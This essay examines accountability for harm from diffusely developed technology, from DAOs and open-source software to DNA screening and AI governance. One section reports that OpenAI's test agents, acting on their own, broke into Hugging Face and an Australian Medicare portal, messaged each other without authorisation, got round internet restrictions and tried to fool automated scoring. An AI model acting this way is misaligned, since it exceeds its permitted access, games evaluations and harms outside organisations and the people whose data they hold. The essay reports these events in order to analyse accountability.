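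AI could push in either direction. It might help people predict the consequences of a policy, or negotiate thousands of agreements that nobody now has time for. It might also concentrate power in a few hands, or end up making the choices itself. *On the emergence of history's reins* describes another possibility, close to Assadi's worry. A company today can respect its owners' and employees' values partly because its competitors are inefficient too, and because their staff also have consciences. AI-run competitors might have neither limitation, and then companies could survive only by pursuing growth.

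Some evidence from the past century suggests that deliberate choice is growing. The campaigns against smallpox and against ozone-destroying chemicals achieved worldwide results that nobody could have aimed for in 1800. Both had a narrow goal and a clear measure of success. Broader attempts to direct history, such as communism, have had large effects that their supporters didn't intend. Humanity seems to have become better at solving particular global problems, but that is a much smaller achievement than choosing its long-term direction.

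### Whether both worries can be true

Selection can be too strong on some things while being too weak on others. A company that is slow to adopt a better production method can go bankrupt within a few years. A society whose shared norms slowly reduce its population may not notice for a century, and there may be no rival to replace it. Hanson thinks that capitalism has changed technology and business too fast for the rest of culture to keep up. The norms and laws that might restrain harmful competition are mostly part of that slower-changing culture.

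Cultural drift could also give way to renewed competition. Assadi thinks today's relaxed conditions may be a brief interval before competition tightens again, and Hanson forecasts an Amish or Haredi majority, which would also be a return of selection. If so, people alive now have unusual freedom and are using it without much idea of where it leads.

But Assadi and Hanson judge the results by different standards. If most couples prefer one child, and would still prefer it after understanding the consequences, Assadi has no complaint about the smaller population. Hanson objects because the couples' way of life will disappear. A society that wins every war and has large families might satisfy Hanson even if hardly anyone wanted to live in it. A person could consistently hold both standards by wanting a future that people would choose and that can also last.

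The largest remedies for competition make cultural drift worse, and the largest remedies for cultural drift make competition worse. A world government could end arms races, but it would probably make cultures more alike and leave no independent society to learn from when its norms went wrong. Splitting the world into isolated and competing cultures would restore variety, but also the pressure to adopt whatever wins. Smaller measures conflict much less. For example, states could agree to limit one dangerous race, such as the race to build the most powerful AI, while leaving their communities free to differ in how they organise work, schooling and family life.

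## Who answers for harm, and who can correct it, when development is diffuse

States can limit a dangerous race by agreement only if they can tell who has broken it. Similarly, people who suffer ordinary harm from technology need to find whoever caused the harm and somebody with the power to stop or repair it. If many independent people contributed to the technology, those harmed may find neither.

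### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials have shaped a harmful decision, people often blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about it. Others blame the whole organisation, but that treats the official who designed a bad policy the same as the clerk who typed it. Thompson wanted to judge each person on what they contributed and on whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only those who couldn't reasonably have known better, and nobody can escape blame by pointing out that someone else would have done the same.

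Officials share an employer that keeps files and job descriptions, but independent developers may never have met. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones that ran ArduPilot, free flight-control software that hobbyists had begun nearly twenty years earlier. The volunteers who wrote it didn't plan the attack and couldn't have stopped it. Hardly any of them would be responsible by Thompson's test, even if a terrorist had used the software. Ukraine's government claimed the attack, but a terrorist might leave investigators with nobody to question except the volunteers.

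The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. She describes four barriers to accountability in computing:

- Many hands. Programmers made errors in the Therac-25's software, engineers left out mechanical safety locks that earlier models had, and managers were slow to believe reports from hospitals.
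- Bugs. People regard software errors as inevitable, so they don't ask whether a particular error came from carelessness.
- The computer as scapegoat. A clerk who blames a wrong bill on the computer often ends the conversation, although somebody chose, programmed or failed to check the computer.
- Ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their programs, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do.

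Open-source developers give up most of the benefits of ownership, but their licences usually also disclaim liability. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Companies and governments worldwide had built it into their systems, often without knowing. The few volunteers who maintained it released a first fix within days, although they owed nobody an explanation. Each company still had to find and update its own copies, which took some of them months.

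Nissenbaum wanted the profession to set a standard of care, so that people could tell a careless bug from an unavoidable one. She also recommended strict liability for companies that sell defective software to consumers, which makes them pay for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. A hospital patient then doesn't need to find the programmer, because the company that sold the machine is liable for every part of it. Strict liability works well when many people contribute to a product that someone sells, but it doesn't help the victim of a free program that an anonymous user has altered.

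### Collingridge's dilemma

Even an actor who is willing to correct a technology may learn of its harms too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

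Leaded petrol followed this course. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that it would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be driving cars that needed it before the public noticed the harm. Carmakers did later design engines around the fuel. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

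Henderson's warning also shows that ignorance was only part of the problem. Early knowledge is of little use unless someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery had died of lead poisoning in 1924, yet for decades afterwards the industry that sold the additive also paid for most of the research on its safety.

Diffuse development worsens the later half of the dilemma. One company could start selling leaded petrol without asking anyone, but removing it required refineries, carmakers, filling stations and drivers to change together, and none of them could arrange that alone.

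However, having many independent developers may keep alternatives available. Collingridge thought people should choose technologies whose errors they can detect quickly and correct cheaply. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he criticised very large projects, such as nuclear power programmes, in which a few organisations commit for decades before they learn whether they were right. People can learn from a hundred small wind turbines of different designs much sooner than from one reactor. This benefit is smaller when all developers adopt the same standard component, as the users of Log4j did.

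### Firms that cannot pay

When an investigator does trace the harm to a firm, a court can order it to pay compensation but can't take more than the firm owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets. Its work has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and spending $1 million on precautions would prevent that harm. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million, so the precautions are worth ten times their cost. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 million it has. Its own expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, so it saves money by taking no precautions.

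In general, if p is the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, A the firm's assets and C the cost of preventing the harm, a firm that cares only about money takes the precaution when

p × (the smaller of A and H) > C

| Firm's assets | Its expected loss | Takes the $1 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| $50 million | $500,000 | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | Yes |
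| $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |

A hundred firms with $10 million each own as much as one firm with $1 billion, but none of them would take the precaution. If each ran a project like this one, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent. Small firms would also start too many such projects. A firm that expected to earn $500,000 from a project would go ahead because its own expected loss is smaller than that, even though the project would do $10 million of harm on average.

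Shavell found that a negligence rule weakens the incentive less than strict liability does, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing if something still goes wrong. Suppose the small firm could halve the risk for $60,000. It wouldn't do so under strict liability, because its expected loss would fall by only $50,000. Under negligence it would, because taking proper care would remove the whole $100,000 expected loss. The firm wouldn't spend $1 million under either rule, though it might if insurance were compulsory.

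In January 2014 a Freedom Industries tank leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into a river in West Virginia, and about 300,000 people lost the use of their tap water. The firm filed for bankruptcy eight days later. Residents received most of their compensation from two larger companies, the water utility and the chemical's manufacturer, which agreed in 2016 to pay up to $151 million. Several of Freedom's managers pleaded guilty to pollution offences. Shavell's simple model leaves out criminal law, which can punish people whose company has no money left, but a prosecution doesn't pay for the damage.

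Firms may even become small on purpose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), found that small companies had multiplied in American industries where workers faced hazards that take years to cause disease. They concluded that larger companies were avoiding liability by leaving the dangerous work to small ones. Large companies can't always pay for the harm they cause either, since no developer could compensate the world for a pandemic.

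### Systems with no one in charge

Some developers have tried to build organisations without any managers a court could question. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs on programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. People who hold the organisation's tokens vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) point out in *Slaying the Dragon* that secret decisions weaken accountability in centralised institutions. A DAO's rules and payments are largely public, but the paper also warns that a few people may hold most of the tokens, that few holders vote, and that control can return to a small group. Schrape (2019), in *Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, traces fifty years of hopes that digital technology would spread power and finds that they have regularly been disappointed.

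The best-known early example, called The DAO, in 2016 raised about $150 million in the cryptocurrency ether to invest according to its members' votes. On 17 June, somebody used a flaw in its code to take about a third of the money. The DAO had no chief executive to sue and no bank that could cancel the transfer, and its published terms gave the code priority over any explanation of it. A person who claimed to be the attacker argued that the code permitted the withdrawal and that the money was therefore his.

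The DAO's own rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, the developers of Ethereum, the blockchain on which The DAO ran, wrote a new version that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether voted informally on the change, and most supported it. On 20 July most of the computers on the network switched to the new version. This is a "fork", in which people change a copy of a system and carry on separately from those who keep the original. Some users kept the original, as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the money.

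The fork corrected nearly all the financial harm, but almost nobody answered for the harm. No court has convicted anyone of the theft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that The DAO had sold securities, but chose not to bring charges. The developers who reversed the theft had no formal duty to justify their choice. This mattered after November 2017, when a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum accounts depended on, freezing over 500,000 ether. The ether's owners asked for a similar rescue, but a vote in 2018 went narrowly against them. They had no forum that could make anyone explain why The DAO's investors deserved help and they didn't.

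The Ooki DAO case shows what happens when a regulator insists on finding someone to hold responsible. Two founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran a company called bZeroX whose software let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, and Kistner told its members that this would protect the business from regulators. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the founders and their company $250,000 in 2022 for offering illegal trading, then sued the DAO. It served the lawsuit through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum, and later served the founders as token holders.

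In June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO after nobody appeared in court to defend it. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the law could treat as a person, and ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and shut down its website. The ruling is a weak test of that legal theory because the judge heard no full defence.

The regulator's case also did nothing for people who had lost money. In November 2021 a hacker had stolen about $55 million from the same system, and victims complained that the DAO's repayment plan would take thousands of years. Some sued, and in 2023 another judge let them argue that certain token holders were partners in a business, which could make each one personally liable for all its debts. The regulator had treated token holders as members of Ooki DAO only if they had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer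 Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from voting. The rule was meant to make DAOs accountable, but it could leave even fewer people willing to supervise them.

Tornado Cash's developers went furthest in removing control. In 2020 they gave up the power to change or stop its central programs, which pool many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. Some users want ordinary financial privacy, and others want to hide stolen money. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million from a single theft.

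In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. The judges reasoned that the law let the government block property, and that programs nobody could control weren't property because nobody could own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Meanwhile, prosecutors pursued the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the undecided charges.

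The central programs keep running whatever happens to Pertsev and Storm. Prosecutors could punish people who had helped build and promote the system, but they could not order them to stop it. No one was in charge of the system that hid the stolen money, but the players of the online game it was stolen from still got their money back. Sky Mavis, the ordinary company behind the game, repaid them, partly with $150 million it raised from investors.

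### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is much easier to question than a DAO. It has offices, executives and detailed records of what its models do. In July 2026, it was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no employee had told them to attack anyone.

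Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and a day later they connected their agents to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

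OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, as early as late May, one team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related system failure on 5 July didn't know how significant those observations were and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. Thompson's problem can therefore arise inside one company, although an investigator there can interview the staff and read the logs.

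OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. In their 91-page report, they found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers to a test, which was a common explanation in the press. But OpenAI had limited the investigation to 7–13 July, and METR and Redwood had no power to punish the company.

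The breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, had happened a month earlier. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
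| Main breach | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI connects the breach to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, heard about the breach after 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it, then knew about it for at least 29 more before telling the agency. The company sent its warning to an email address for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Much of the delay came from OpenAI, but the government was also slow to pass the warning to people who could demand an explanation.

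On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned to report even partial information. In a sign of improvement, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours the week before the hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

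To correct the models, OpenAI also isolated the weights of the internal model that had led the Hugging Face attack and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused this training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in the training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI could make these pauses because it had kept the models' weights on its own servers.

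OpenAI chose these pauses itself, while outside authorities mostly asked questions. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen American state attorneys general told the company in August to preserve its records. Senators of both parties demanded information. One of them, Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions and said that continuing to test after detecting the behaviour was reckless, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

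On 16 November California sued OpenAI. California claims public nuisance and unfair competition and asks the court to require secure testing and monitoring, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. This argument addresses Nissenbaum's scapegoat problem, since calling the agents "rogue" can draw attention away from the people who decided how to test them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to an NBC News report relayed by SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. No court has yet tested these allegations.

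California wants $2,500 for each violation, so the penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for further incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the orders about testing could matter more than the fine.

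Australian police had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government instead plans to introduce a law in 2027 that will require AI companies to disclose breaches and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both acknowledged to parliament that disclosure was still voluntary.

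Because the developer was identifiable, people could trace the cause, question an executive and stop the model, but that didn't guarantee anybody would do so quickly. The Soviet officials behind the Sverdlovsk anthrax release were also identifiable, and they lied for 13 years. The useful difference was that OpenAI faced other companies, journalists, foreign governments and courts that it didn't control.

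### Exit, competition, reputation and forking

Supporters of diffuse development reply that it doesn't always need a forum, because people can correct it by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and contrasted it with "voice", or complaining in the hope of improvement. A customer who stops buying a bad product doesn't have to prove who designed it badly. If enough customers leave, the company has to improve the product or close.

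Customers who stop using a product can get it fixed faster than a court could. When the pandemic made the video-calling service Zoom popular in early 2020, users discovered serious security and privacy problems. New York City told its schools to stop using it, and SpaceX banned it too. On 1 April, Zoom's chief executive promised to stop adding features for 90 days and work on security instead. Alternatives were easy to find, the customers themselves were at risk, and they learned about the problem while it could still be fixed.

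Forking differs from ordinary competition because people who leave can take a copy of the product with them. In 2014, after researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that protects internet connections, some programmers copied the code, removed parts they considered unsafe and released their own version. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network that runs on a blockchain, and cryptocurrency exchanges used their customers' tokens to help him take control of the network. Less than three weeks after the takeover, many users copied the network under a new name, Hive, and left out most of the tokens he had acquired, which was faster than a court could have restored their community.

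But a fork helps only the people who move to it. Anyone who still runs the old version keeps the old flaw, just as The DAO's thief kept the stolen money on Ethereum Classic. Forking also takes skill, and a person who quits a messaging service without their friends loses touch with them. Hirschman added that exit can weaken voice. He found that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of pressing the railway to improve, and public money kept the railway running.

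Reputation restrains a firm much less when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a firm can save $1 million by skipping a precaution, but would lose $5 million in future profit if its customers found out and left. It will take the precaution if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Now suppose the precaution protects only strangers, and a tenth of the customers would leave on their behalf. The firm stands to lose only $500,000, so it will skip the precaution even if discovery is certain. Outsiders aren't customers, so they can't take their own business elsewhere, though they can still organise boycotts or persuade large buyers to act.

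A child who breathed lead from passing cars couldn't avoid it by choosing a different petrol. Australians with data in the government's Medicare portal couldn't have protected it by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Exit would work for them only if they could leave the road or the health system, and doing so would burden them heavily while barely affecting the company.

These methods also can't repair irreversible harm. Ethereum's developers could return stolen ether because a shared record determines who owns it, and they could change that record. Changing a record can't bring back an extinct species or retrieve a private file that strangers have copied. If a laboratory releases a deadly pathogen, the loss of its reputation and all its funding won't end the outbreak.

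Exit and reputation also depend on people finding out about the harm. Customers couldn't leave OpenAI over the Medicare breach, and competitors couldn't use it to advertise a safer product, until OpenAI decided to report it. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

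## Ways to keep development diffuse and still accountable

The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI decided to send an email. A law could have required the company to send it within days, without restricting which AI models anyone may build. In principle, then, developers can be held accountable without central control of development. An authority can control one substance or require one kind of report and leave developers free in everything else. Whether that is enough depends on the danger and on whether the people responsible can be found.

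| Arrangement | What it controls | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules for a shared resource | How much each user takes | Users to one another |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Producers to governments, and governments to one another |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sales of dangerous sequences | Customers to suppliers |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether a firm can pay for harm | Firms to insurers and courts |
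| Buterin's soft pause | Industrial AI chips | Chip owners to international bodies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of commercial digital products | Manufacturers to national authorities |
| Illinois audits | Safety procedures of the largest AI developers | Developers to auditors and the state |
| Rules for markets of AI agents | Dealings between agents | Agents' owners to the market's overseers |

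### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that shared something each member could overuse, such as a pasture or an irrigation canal, without government control or division into private property. Many scholars expected people in that position to ruin what they shared. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter, which neighbours could check by counting cows.

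Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed. She identified eight design principles in the lasting ones:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
- Most people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, check the resource and what each person takes.
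- A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to make rules.
- If the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups work within larger ones.

The last principle describes polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities make and enforce rules at different scales. Around Valencia, Spain, farmers on each irrigation canal elect their own officials, and the canals' chief officials meet every Thursday as a water court.

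The field evidence is fairly good. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of community resource management and found the principles well supported, though they split three of the principles into more precise parts. Wai Fung Lam compared about 150 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems generally got water to the far end of the canal more reliably than government-run ones. But these institutions were not randomly assigned, so communities whose members already trusted one another may have found it easier both to adopt the principles and to succeed. Ostrom also rated some of her own cases as fragile, including the fishery at Alanya.

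These communities had advantages that people who face a global technological risk usually lack. Suppose a fisher gains $500 by taking someone else's spot, and the others then keep him out of spots worth $50 a week. After ten weeks he has lost all he gained. The people he cheated can see his boat, and he has to go on living with them. The victims of a pathogen released from a laboratory may not know which laboratory released it, and a single release may leave no chance to correct the laboratory's behavior with a milder penalty. Eight billion people also cannot easily help write the rules.

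Paul Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, examined this difficulty for global resources and emerging technologies and concluded that the principles carry over to a considerable extent but need changes, such as more investment in science, because people can't see many of the risks for themselves. Ostrom herself recommended a polycentric approach to climate change, where cities and firms can cut emissions without waiting for a treaty. Each cut in emissions helps a little, but containing a pathogen is a weakest-link good, so ninety-nine careful cities gain much less from their efforts if the hundredth is careless.

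### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows that common rules can bind producers worldwide without a world government. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve CFC production, then to end it almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Companies could still invent any replacement that the treaty didn't restrict.

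Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty was meant to phase out. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, from the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The treaty also provides accountability in Bovens's sense. Each government reports its production and trade every year. A committee of ten governments questions those that miss their targets, and the treaty's members together can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's trading rights. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other countries helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

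Several conditions made this easier:

- There were few producers. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.
- Companies could find substitutes at a bearable cost, and DuPont expected to sell some of them.
- Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost more of its market as others joined.
- Rich countries have paid over $4 billion to help poorer ones change their factories.

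Even so, in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. It took about six years to notice the problem, but the delay was tolerable because ozone recovers and the extra gas did limited damage.

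Some substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce those too. A treaty on dangerous software would be harder to make work. Instruments can't detect copied files the way they detect gases in the atmosphere, and a developer who wants the most capable AI model may not accept a safer substitute.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

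When a technology has too many users to supervise, a government or an industry may be able to control a supply that most of them need. For example, many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A careful company compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Biologists can still choose their own research, except when they order DNA from something like the smallpox virus.

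Companies began screening gene synthesis orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, says its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. An attacker can choose a supplier outside the consortium, so the chance that their order is screened may be lower than 80 per cent.

In a 2024 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The orders came from a biosecurity organisation, so the suppliers might have treated a suspicious stranger differently. But the test showed that splitting and disguising a sequence could get it past most of their screening software.

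Having many DNA suppliers helps an attacker if each keeps its suspicions to itself. Suppose ten companies each catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, independently of one another. Someone who tries all ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one, even though at least one will almost certainly refuse. If every company had to immediately report refused orders to the rest, the same attacker would usually fail after one or two attempts.

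The law is weaker than the technology. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from DNA suppliers that screen orders, which affected much of the market but did not require any company to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. As these machines improve, screening mail orders will cover less of the DNA supply unless the machines screen sequences too.

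### Liability with compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's judgement-proof problem, in which a firm with $10 million in assets skips a $1 million precaution against a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. If the law makes the firm insure the full $1 billion, an insurer that charges just enough to cover expected claims will set the premium at $10 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it. The firm then saves about $9 million by taking the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm took it.

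American nuclear power has worked this way since 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up their own institute to inspect plants, and its ratings can affect what an operator pays for property insurance.

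But the same law limits what the industry has to pay. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. An accident that expensive would cost twelve times what the American fund could pay, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. No insurer could cover a pandemic that killed billions.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for near misses, before a disaster that could leave them bankrupt or the courts unable to function. Judges would have to estimate how close the disaster had been, which experts may dispute for years.

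### Buterin's liability rules and soft pause

In his 2025 essay, Buterin considers two ways to restrain AI in case it becomes very powerful before the defences in his d/acc programme are ready. He begins with liability, because rules about harm go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. California's failed AI bill, SB 1047, for example, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million.

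Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI system does. He thinks this would encourage developers to build tools that follow their users' instructions closely, instead of systems that act on their own. Although some users are anonymous or have no money, he argues that the average customer of an AI company does have money and will want a product that won't get them sued. He also accepts holding AI developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable. These rules are hard to apply to open-weight models, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

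His more unusual idea is to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI system took over a company's servers and used them to cause a catastrophe, the company would have to pay for leaving them insecure. Every owner of a computer or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to improve its defences, whoever the attacker was. A negligence rule would be fairer, because this one could make a hospital with old machines liable for an attack that an expert team could hardly have stopped, while the attacker remained unknown.

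Buterin admits that liability does not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. His "soft pause" would work in these steps:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
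2. The hardware runs only if it receives three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies can't keep one owner's hardware running and stop another's.
4. If a dangerous situation arises, any of the bodies withholds its signature and the hardware stops.

With 1 per cent of the computing power, a training run that now takes three months would take 25 years. With 10 per cent, it would take two and a half years. Governments would need to begin well in advance, because older chips would not have the control. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and all new hardware had the control, it would take a little over three years before a pause could stop 90 per cent of the stock, and almost seven before it could stop 99 per cent.

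This does bring some central control back into a decentralised programme, since three bodies acting through one mechanism could stop most advanced AI work on Earth. Buterin warns in the same essay that central authority is often the source of risk, but he doesn't explain who could question these bodies or dismiss their leaders. Still, they would have much less power than a world government, because they could not choose which company wins, read anyone's data or stop work on ordinary laptops. The all-or-nothing signature would also make it harder to exempt an army, unless that army could make its own chips.

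The number of signatures required also matters. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly withholding its signature, perhaps because a powerful state puts pressure on it. The chance of an unnecessary pause is 14 per cent if all three signatures are required and 0.7 per cent if any two are enough. If the danger is real and each body has a 30 per cent chance of failing to withhold its signature, the chance that the hardware keeps running is 3 per cent when it needs three signatures and 22 per cent when it needs two. Buterin's version, which requires all three, is therefore better at stopping a disaster but worse at resisting misuse by one of the bodies.

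Nobody has built the system or persuaded governments to adopt it. It would replace the voluntary promises in the 2026 appeals to slow AI with a technical control, but states would still have to agree to install it.

### Open-source stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act

Companies around the world depended on Log4j, which was maintained by a few volunteers who had no obligation to them. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of the responsibility for such software on the companies that make money from it. A manufacturer that sells a product with digital parts in the EU must design it securely and deal with flaws throughout a support period. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including any free components. The Act places no duties on people who only contribute code to somebody else's open-source project, or on developers who publish free software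 without making money from it.

The Act also creates an intermediate category, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and plays a main part in keeping it going. It must have a written cybersecurity policy that authorities can verify. According to the *stewards playbook* from the OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, it must also report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. It cannot put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software it supports. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines, so an authority can question a steward and demand corrections but has little power to penalise it.

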